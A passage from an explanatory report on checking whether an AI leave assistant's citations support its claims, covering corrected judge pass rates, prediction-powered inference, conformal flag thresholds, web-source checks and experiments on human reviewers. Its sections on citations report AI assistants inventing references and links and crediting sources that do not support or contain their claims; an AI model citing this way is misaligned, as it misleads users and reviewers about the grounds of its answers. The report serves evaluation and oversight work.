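These two figures illustrate how unstable the correction is. They aren't corrected leaderboard scores, because the leaderboard averages both judges, also counts evasive responses as failures, and covers different answers from the 320 in the validation. The correction divides by J, so an error of one point in the observed rate becomes 2.5 points with GPT-5's J of 0.40 and about 3 points with Gemini's 0.32. It can also give a rate above 100%. GPT-5 passed 73% of the grounded answers, so with its error rates this happens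 whenever the observed rate is above 73%.

The margin of error has to include uncertainty about the checker's own error rates. Leaving out some adjustments that Lee and colleagues make for small samples, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J

Here p is the observed rate on n claims, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ and q₀ are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of grounded and ungrounded claims in the labelled set. Suppose the leave checker passes 78% of 2,000 new claims. Treating its verdicts as correct would give an estimate of 78% plus or minus 1.8 points, while the corrected estimate is 80% plus or minus 8.4 points. Checking a million more claims would reduce the margin only to 7.8 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 200 labels.

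Those 200 human labels give a better estimate on their own. If HR drew the claims at random, the labels alone put the true rate at 80%, plus or minus 5.5 points. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two model responses. None of the seven judges they tested there was good enough for corrected scores to improve on the human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

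The correction is more useful when the labels are old. HR might label 200 claims in January and want to know in June whether the assistant has got worse. The January labels give the checker's error rates, which the formula can use to correct June's pass rate. This works only if the checker's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same.

### Prediction-powered inference

When the labels are a random sample of the claims that the company wants to measure, prediction-powered inference normally gives a narrower margin. It takes the checker's pass rate on a large set of claims and adds the average amount by which the checker was wrong on the labelled sample:

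estimate = checker's pass rate on the large set + (human pass rate on the sample − checker's pass rate on the sample)

For the leave assistant, this is 78% + (80% − 78%), or 80%. The method doesn't use the checker's sensitivity or specificity. It also doesn't divide by J, so a weak checker can't push the result to an extreme value.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large random samples this estimate varies less than the Rogan-Gladen one unless the checker is perfect. A refined version called PPI++ does better still by choosing how far to trust the checker:

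estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (checker's pass rate on the large set − checker's pass rate on the sample)

When λ is 1, this is the ordinary method, and when λ is 0, it ignores the checker. PPI++ picks the value that gives the smallest margin, which is about 0.5 for the leave checker. With 200 labelled claims and 2,000 others, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, points |
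|---|---:|---:|
| Checker's raw pass rate | 78% | ±1.8, but biased |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 80% | ±8.4 |
| Human labels alone | 80% | ±5.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 80% | ±5.5 |
| PPI++ | 80% | ±4.6 |

PPI++ helps about as much here as labelling another 90 claims. This usefully but modestly reduces the labelling needed, and the reduction would be smaller with a worse checker. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chat models, with 40 to 50 votes as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction and 27 to 30 points with PPI++, but an interval from the labelled votes alone would have been about 25 points wide. The judges in that test were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and seem to have added almost nothing.

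The labelled claims have to be a random sample. If HR officers label only the claims that look suspicious, the average correction will be wrong for the rest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on these methods assumes that earlier results don't influence which items people label next. Extensions exist for other designs, but a random draw is simpler.

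The labels also have to be current. Suppose the true rate drops to 50% by June, so the checker passes 60% of answers. Adding January's correction of 2 points gives 62%, while the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct rate, 50%. The company can use PPI++ if it labels a new random sample every time it reports a figure. Otherwise, Rogan-Gladen is the better choice, provided the checker's error rates haven't changed.

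### Comparing two models with shared labels

Reusing old labels is riskier when the company wants to compare two models. Suppose it may replace the model behind the leave assistant, and HR has labelled claims only from the old one. 80% of each model's claims are correct, but the new model's mistakes sound more convincing, so the checker catches only 50% of them instead of 70%. The checker then passes 82% of the new model's claims. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 87%, so the new model appears 7 points more accurate than the old one when they are equally accurate.

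Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this can reverse a comparison. The test used biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Gemma 3 12B's known true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. Two language models judged the answers, and Fiedler estimated the gap in several ways. Positive numbers favour Gemma, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

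| Method | Gap with Mistral Large as judge | Gap with Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

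The raw scores already favored the wrong model. Correcting them with shared labels made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B, and the intervals still clearly excluded zero. This happened because the judges were much worse at assessing one of the models. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing. Separate labels removed the false confidence, but the Rogan-Gladen intervals became too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but exaggerated the gap.

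Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking whether the difference is close to zero. A large difference rules out shared labels, but using them can still give a wrong result when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, where the models were almost tied, the 95% intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The correction with shared labels still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. These were exam questions that didn't test grounding, so they show that a reversal can happen but don't indicate how often it would happen with a leave assistant.

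Changing the judge can also change the result of a comparison. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* describes a pilot in which two models differed slightly when Claude Haiku judged their responses, but not when a stronger Claude model judged the same responses. Before switching models, the company should label a random sample of answers from both, preferably to the same questions, and publish the checker's sensitivity and specificity for each model alongside the comparison.

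### Setting a threshold for flags

The company can use a corrected average to find out how many claims are ungrounded, but not which ones. To decide which to flag, the company needs a threshold. Many checkers give each citation a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means support is more likely, and software flags every citation that scores at or below the threshold. People often use 0.5 only because it is in the middle.

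Goo and colleagues choose the threshold with a method called split conformal prediction, which aims for a stated catch rate:

1. Collect citations that people have labelled as unsupported. Call their number n.
2. Run the checker on them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a target catch rate, such as 90%, and calculate k = (n + 1) × target, rounded up.
4. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold, and flag every new citation that scores the same or lower.

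With 99 known unsupported citations and a target of 90%, k is 100 × 0.9, or 90, so the threshold is the 90th-smallest score.

We can prove this by ranking the score of one new unsupported citation together with the 99 known ones. If the new citation is the same sort of case as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the lowest 90 places, where it scores no higher than the threshold and the software flags it. Ties can only raise this chance, since the software also flags a citation that scores exactly the threshold. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or on how good the checker is.

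The "+ 1" in the formula matters when there are few labeled errors. In tests by Goo and colleagues with 25 known errors, using the score below which 90% of them fell as the threshold caught only 85% of new errors, while the conformal rule caught 92%. With fewer than nine known errors, k is larger than n and the conformal rule gives no threshold for a 90% target. Finding errors also means labeling many citations that turn out to be fine. If a fifth of the leave assistant's citations are unsupported, HR has to label about 500 to find 99 unsupported ones, and if one in twenty is, about 2,000.

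The 90% is also an average over many possible sets of 99 labels. The real catch rate of a threshold based on one set would usually be between 83% and 95%, and the company wouldn't know where in that range it fell.

#### Easy and hard errors

The proof assumes that new unsupported citations are exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning the two are similar enough that their order carries no information. Goo and colleagues show how badly the method can fail when this assumption doesn't hold. They set a threshold using claims paired with the wrong passage from the same research paper. These mismatches were easy to spot, and the checker gave them an average score of 0.20. A threshold of 0.42 caught 90% of them, as intended.

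Goo and colleagues then applied that threshold to 71 unsupported claims from SciFact, where the passage was on the right subject but contradicted the claim. The average score was 0.50, and the threshold caught 37% of the claims. A threshold set to reach 98% on the easy cases caught only 61%. They describe the SciFact cases as deliberately hard, so the catch rate for a working system would probably lie between the rates for the easy and hard cases.

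A company could easily make the same mistake by pairing claims about carry-over with the page on sick leave. This is the quickest way to produce unsupported citations for the leave assistant, but a checker will catch these much more easily than "You can carry over five days without asking your manager" with a citation to the real rule. The labelled errors should be ones the assistant actually made.

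Goo and colleagues suggest labelling at least 200 flagged citations from the system in question. But labelling only flagged citations misses the unsupported ones that the checker scored highly, so the threshold would come out too low. It is safer to label a random sample that includes citations the checker passed.

#### The cost in false flags

Because the method guarantees only a catch rate, a poor checker can meet its target by flagging almost everything. When Goo and colleagues set the threshold on easy cases, the checker flagged about 3% of the citations from OpenScholar and 6% of those from PaperQA2, another AI research assistant. To catch 90% of the hard cases, they had to raise the threshold from 0.42 to 0.83, and the checker then flagged about 46% of the citations from working systems.

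Suppose the leave assistant produces 1,000 citations, of which 50 are unsupported, and its checker behaves in the same way. The checker would flag 460 citations, including 45 of the 50 unsupported ones. The other 415 would be false alarms, so an HR officer who read all 460 would find about one real error in every ten. Lowering the target to 80% would leave the officer fewer citations to read, but about five more unsupported citations would reach employees.

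## Checking citations to web pages and publications

So far, the leave assistant's sources have been handbook passages that the company supplied. Suppose the company lets it search the web for questions the handbook doesn't cover, such as the Irish law on unused leave for staff in the Dublin office. The assistant might cite a government page, a law firm's blog or a journal article. Nobody at the company chose these sources, so HR has to check the source as well as the claim it is cited for.

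The order below saves work, because the early checks are cheap and a citation that fails one often doesn't need the rest.

| Check | How to do it | Can software do it without a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look up its title, authors and year in a database | Yes |
| Does it open? | Request the page and see whether readable text comes back | Yes |
| Is it on the topic? | Compare the page with the claim | Roughly, by counting shared words |
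| Does it support the claim? | Compare the facts, numbers and dates | No |
| Is it reliable? | Find out who owns the site and who wrote the page | Partly, from a list of known sites |
| Is it current? | Find out whether a later version or rule has replaced it | Partly, from the dates on the page |

The first two checks are nearly the same for a web page, but a publication can exist without a working link. A working link can also lead to a different publication, so software should compare the title on the page with the title in the reference.

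### Invented references

A model without web search has to recall references from its training, and some of the results look right but don't exist. A few have even got into published papers. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten small and mid-sized models without search. The prompts covered about 100 topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Software looked up each reference in three databases of publications and scored the match out of 100:

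score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. A reference that scored at least 80 counted as real, and anything lower counted as invented. By this rule, 42% of the references were invented, ranging from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Many of the references that failed pointed to real publications but had wrong details. A reference with the correct title but the wrong authors and year scores 60 and fails, although a reader could easily find the paper. Of the references that failed, 58% scored between 65 and 79, and only 6% scored below 30, which Naser treats as no resemblance to any real publication. Naser also had a model with web search look for a sample of the failures. It found 71 of 75 from the 65–79 group and 8 of 75 from those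 with lower scores. Applying these rates to the whole set suggests that about 17% of the references were invented.

However, the overall failure rate of 42% understates the risk for someone who asks a model to recall papers. By the strict rule, 74% of references failed when the prompt asked for recent work and 55% when it asked for foundational work. The overall rate is presumably lower because it includes prompts that gave the models a list of papers to choose from. Models probably do worse on recent papers because few training documents mention them.

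Newer models were not always better. The failure rate fell from 45% for GPT-4o-mini to 11% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 49% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 57% for Haiku 4.5. Naser left out the largest models, so these rates are weak evidence of how those models perform.

Naser also reports that 3,030 responses to prompts that told the models not to cite anything contained no references. Naser concludes from this that models invent references only when asked for them, but the result shows only that the models followed the instruction.

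### Agreement between models

Naser found that agreement between models is a good sign that a reference is real. Of the titles that appeared in only one model's output, 16.5% matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those that appeared in two models' outputs and 95.6% of those that appeared in three or more. Asking one model the same question three times helped almost as much, since 89% of the titles that appeared in at least two runs were real, compared with 29% of those that appeared once.

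Naser describes the rise from 16.5% to 95.6% as a 5.8-fold improvement, which exaggerates the benefit because the 16.5% applies only to titles that no other model named. Across all the references, 58% matched a real publication, so a user who starts with an ordinary list and keeps only what three models agree on raises the share of real references from roughly 58% to 96%. Even that may overstate the benefit if the agreement figures include the prompts that supplied a list, since some of the agreement would then come from models picking from the same real papers.

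The filter also favours famous work. For each model, the real papers it named had a median of at least 359 citations, in fields where the usual median is 50 to 100. A correct reference to an obscure paper would probably fail the agreement test. Agreement between related models is weaker evidence, because they tend to name the same papers. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of their combined titles, while most pairs of models shared 15% to 25%.

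When a database covers the subject, looking up the reference is simpler than asking three models and gives a direct answer. Software can also screen references by their wording alone. Naser trained a program to do this. One clue was "et al.", which appeared in only 5% of the failed references, compared with 22% of the real ones. The program was tested on pairs of randomly chosen references, one real and one failed, from a model it had not seen in training. It rated the real one as more likely to be real about 83% of the time. That is accurate enough to decide which references to look up first, but not to reject one. None of these methods tests whether the publication supports the claim.

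### Working links and unsupported claims

Models that search the web rarely give a dead link, so the support check matters more for them. In May 2026 Onweller and colleagues had 14 models search the web and write research reports with citations. A program without a language model extracted each sentence and its links, and another fetched the pages. A language model then judged whether each page was on the topic and whether it supported the sentence. These are eight of the 14 models:

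| Model | Questions that produced a cited report | Links that worked | Pages on the topic | Claims that passed the fact check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
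| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Pixtral Large (open) | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |

For the 11 frontier models in the full set, at least 94% of links worked, but only 39% to 77% of claims passed the fact check. A reader who opened a few of GPT-5.4's links and saw relevant pages would have little reason to suspect that half the claims had failed.

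Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy, but it measures citation support. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the judge uncertain, so many failed claims may be true. Three other choices also affect the scores:

- **Shared citations.** If the leave assistant wrote three sentences about Irish law and put one link after the third, the program would attach that link to all three. A page that covers only the last sentence would then produce two failures for sentences the assistant arguably never cited. This penalises models that cite once per paragraph more than those that cite every sentence, so it could change the ranking.
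- **Shortened pages.** The judge of topic saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't state a limit for the fact check. If the same one applied, the judge would have missed any support further down the page, the problem that Goo and colleagues warn about.
- **An untested judge.** The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they give no sensitivity or specificity, so nobody can correct the scores. The judge may also have been lenient in places, because its instructions let a claim pass if it was merely "consistent" with the page.

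The number of questions behind each row is also unclear. The paper refers to 130 research questions, but Pixtral Large's success rate of 16.7% would be 21.7 of them, which is not a whole number. The rate matches 5 out of 30, and the other 13 success rates also fit 30 questions or a multiple of 30. If there were 30 questions, Pixtral Large's fact-check score is based on five reports and Claude Opus 4.5's on 27. A report can contain dozens of claims, but claims from the same report are not independent.

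The gap between working links and supported claims is probably too large for these problems to explain entirely. The exact percentages are much less certain, and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have been released since the test.

### The effect of more searching

Onweller and colleagues also limited how many times two of the models could call their search tools. The share of claims that passed the fact check fell as the limit rose:

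| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall of about 42% given in the abstract is in percentage points. The fall was 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. At least 92% of links worked at every limit.

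Some rows contain few claims. Claude Opus 4.6's percentages for ten calls are consistent with a total of 39 claims, or a multiple of 39. If the total is 39, the margin of error on 74.4% is about 14 points, so small differences between neighbouring rows can't be distinguished from chance. GPT-5.4's overall fall is much harder to attribute to chance.

The researchers attribute this to information overload, meaning that a model that has read more pages is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page. That is plausible, but the experiment changed only the limit on tool calls, which may also affect what the model writes. A model that can search only twice may write a short report with a few safe claims, while one that searches 150 times may write many detailed claims and attach several sentences to each link. Comparing reports of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.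 Until then, the company should test the leave assistant with the search limit it plans to use, because a test with two searches could miss errors that appear when the assistant searches much more.

### Reliable and current pages

A page can support a claim and still be a poor source. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,996 pages from the responses of 12 systems to 100 questions: eight language models with search, three AI search tools and Google Search. A language model scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight measures: relevance, factual accuracy, objectivity, freshness, ownership, author, site reputation and layout.

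GPT-5 had the highest combined score, 89.1 out of 100, followed by Grok 4.1 Fast with 83.4. The other ten systems scored between 78.3 and 81.8, with Google Search at 79.9. Those ten scores are too close together to base a purchase on, especially as one of the researchers works for Gensee, whose search tool came third.

The judge also scored freshness inaccurately. On 45 pages that two graduate students had graded, its freshness scores were wrong by 0.91 points on average, while the 12 systems' averages differed by only 0.68. Random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of pages, but a bias towards certain kinds of page would not. The judge's examples came from the same 45 pages, so its errors on new pages are probably larger.

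Jin and colleagues found almost no correlation between freshness and the other seven measures. If that is right, a site's good reputation is no evidence that its page is up to date, and HR needs to check the two separately. Dates alone don't show whether a rule is current. The scoring rules give full marks to a page updated within the past year, but a law firm may redesign its site without correcting an outdated leave rule, and a law from decades ago may still be in force. For the Dublin question, an HR officer has to find out when the rule took effect and whether a later one replaced it.

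### The broadcasters' study of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI assistants' sourcing in ordinary use for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages for accuracy, sourcing, context, and how the assistant handled opinion.

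They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20%.

| Assistant | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---:|
| Gemini | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| Copilot | 15% |
| Perplexity | 15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the total, and the combined rate for the other three is about 18%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a wrong or unverifiable sourcing claim, often crediting a broadcaster but linking to something else or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers.

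The wording of the questions may have encouraged that behaviour. Each one began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material, such as "Use DW sources where possible", which most people wouldn't write. The broadcasters also want more control over how AI companies use their work, so they have an interest in the result. The 31% isn't comparable with Onweller and colleagues' failure rates, because it counts answers instead of claims and includes answers with no source.

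The examples show failures at every stage of the checks. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all invented links, some of them to the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had deleted an article. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made one. Gemini presented a satirical Radio France segment as fact. A list of trusted sites would not catch this mistake because Radio France would be on it.

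The EBU was still citing this study in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The assistants changed during the research and have changed since. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in the first round, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second.

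Chatbots still do poorly in more recent tests on election questions. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. In September NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, published an audit of 168 election answers from seven chatbots. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like local news, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. All the links to these sites could have passed the first four checks.

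### Changed pages, paywalls and archived copies

Web pages can change after an assistant cites them. Suppose the leave assistant cites a government page in December, the government rewrites the page in January, and an HR officer checks the citation in March. If the page no longer supports the claim, the officer can't tell whether the assistant made a mistake or the rule changed. The officer needs the December text to judge the original answer, and the current page to decide whether employees can still rely on it.

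The system should therefore save the text it gave the model, with the web address, the time and a hash, as it does for the handbook. When nobody saved the text, a public archive such as the Wayback Machine, which keeps dated copies of web pages, can help. But its nearest copy may be weeks too early or too late, and it often has nothing from behind a login. The company could also ask an archive to save each public page when the assistant cites it, which would give employees a lasting link. The company would still need its own copy, because a site can send different text to different visitors.

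Onweller and colleagues trace failed links to three causes, and each needs a different response. If the request timed out, software can retry later. If the page has moved or disappeared, an archived copy may exist. If a paywall or a filter against automated visitors blocked the request, a person may be able to open the page. Software can also wrongly mark a link as working, because some sites return a "page not found" message or only the first paragraph of a paywalled article as though the request had succeeded.

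An employee without a subscription can't verify a claim that cites a paywalled source, even if the source is excellent, so it is best to count these citations separately. Suppose HR checks 100 citations and finds that 70 support their claims, 10 don't, and 20 are behind paywalls. The support rate is 70% if HR counts the paywalled ones as failures and 87.5% if it leaves them out, so the company should publish all three counts.

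Even if links rarely break, a report with many of them is likely to end up with a broken one. If 1% of links break each month, independently of one another, about 89% will still work after a year, but the chance that all ten links in a ten-link report still work is only about 30%. A monthly test would find the broken links but miss pages that still open and now give a different rule. To catch those, software can search the current page for the saved passage and send the citation to an HR officer if the wording has changed.

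## What experiments show about people checking AI output

Many of the checks described so far end with an HR officer reading an answer and deciding whether it is right. Researchers have tested how well people do this by giving them AI output with known errors and counting how many they find.

### Physicians reviewing drafted messages

Some US health systems use a language model to draft replies to patients' messages, and a physician edits each draft before sending it. Biro and colleagues published a test of this arrangement in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington took part in a simulation, and each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors.

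Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in the four drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child for a stomach bug.

Each error got past 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians (65% to 75%), a range that epocrates, a medical reference service, also reports. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without any edits, and only one physician fixed all four errors. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

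For each faulty draft, at least 13 physicians left the error in, but at most nine sent the draft unedited. So at least four physicians edited the draft and still sent the error. If the leave assistant's records show that an officer reworded an answer, the company can't conclude that the officer checked the number of days.

The sample was small, so when 13 out of 20 physicians missed an error, the true share who would miss it could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. The four errors tested also can't represent every mistake a model makes. No real patient was at risk, which may have made the physicians less careful, although they may also have faced fewer interruptions than in a clinic. Every physician started from a draft, so the study doesn't show how many would have missed the blood clot when writing the reply themselves.

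Physicians may also use drafts differently at work than in the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. That suggests more caution but doesn't show how many errors they caught.

### Giving physicians faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half received error-free suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

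| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, points (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Cases with the right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 (10.0 to 26.6) |

These scores are averages across all six cases. If the faulty suggestions affected only the three cases they appeared in, the gap in reasoning scores on those cases was about 28 points. The physicians could ignore ChatGPT, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted it.

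The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines two effects. Physicians given faulty advice lost the help that good advice would have provided, and some may also have abandoned a diagnosis they would have got right alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports evidence for the second effect from a simulated diagnosis study, in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

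Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

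### Checking figures against a table

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these experiments, used a task closer to that of an officer who compares a leave answer with the handbook. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a sentence giving a figure "according to the AI", and the workers had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers wrote these sentences themselves, so they controlled the errors. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

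Workers judged about two-thirds of the seven correctly. Someone who rejected every figure would have scored 57%. How often they caught an error depended heavily on its type:

| Error in the AI's figure | Catch rate |
|---|---:|
| A misspelling, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the task's definitions | 31% |

The workers who missed the third kind of error could see the definitions at the bottom of every screen. By analogy, an officer would probably notice "fifty days" where the handbook allows five, but would much more easily miss an answer that correctly quotes a rule for a different group of staff.

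Beck and colleagues also randomly varied three parts of the task:

- **Entering the right figure.** Some workers who rejected a figure had to type in the correct one. They rejected fewer figures overall, so they missed more errors but also made fewer false objections. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others.
- **Pay.** A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference.
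- **First impressions.** The first three figures were either all right or all wrong. This had no meaningful effect on how workers judged the remaining seven.

Beck and colleagues describe the first result as reduced engagement, but accuracy didn't fall. Workers seem to have needed more doubt before objecting, much as a lower threshold makes an automatic checker flag fewer citations. Fewer false objections in exchange for more missed errors would be a bad trade for the leave assistant, because a false objection takes an officer a few minutes to deal with, while a missed error can make an employee lose five days of leave.

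Attitudes to AI predicted workers' results better than age or sex did. About 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. The more sceptical workers caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so sceptics may have differed in other ways too.

### Looking things up after seeing the answer

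Online workers with a minute per table may need more time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people far more in *Confirmation bias*, paying 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants said how likely they thought each option was and then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes before giving a final answer.

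GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and the participants ended up right on 73% to 74%. Half of them also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4, but it gave no overall benefit. After searching, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Offering some participants a bonus of $15 per correct answer didn't prevent this.

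Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. They suggest that participants became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. Similarly, if an answer about leave gives the right expiry date but the wrong limit, an officer who confirms the date may feel surer about the limit too. This is a practical reason to check each claim separately.

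Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, so seeing the answers seems not to have changed the average, though it may have made people's scores more alike. Scores in the group of ten ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Most of the 106 scored close to 75%, which is what someone would get by accepting every answer. The group of ten was not part of the random assignment, so this comparison is only suggestive.

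### How readers use citations

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) found that students seldom looked at the sources for AI answers. They asked 12 undergraduates to use nine AI systems and judge the accuracy of the answers, but did not mention references. The students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Average satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some systems with poor references.

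A study of twelve students can't establish how people in general behave. The students might already have known the answers to some questions, such as why leaves change colour. Mouse movements also don't show when a student reads the name of a source and decides it looks trustworthy. But these students had been told to judge accuracy, so people without that instruction may click even less.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to label the user's next message in each of 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of real chatbot conversations. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of these answers and went along with the rest.

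That percentage doesn't measure how often people verify answers, because it counts users who type "Are you sure?", which only asks the same system. It also leaves out anyone who opened a source, was satisfied and moved on, since the collections don't record clicks. Scrutiny was very uneven. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned or disputed at least 71% of the answers.

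The answers often gave no source to open. About 32% of them appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Biswas and Lin detected the appeals by their wording, and about a third of the matches they checked were mistakes. After correcting for those mistakes, about 16 answers made such an appeal for every one that contained a web address. The true gap may be smaller because the saved conversations had lost some of their links.

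Readers who check the citations can still make mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports a test with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows what happened when either the physician's first answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both.

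| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source did |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI right, physician wrong: changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician right: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

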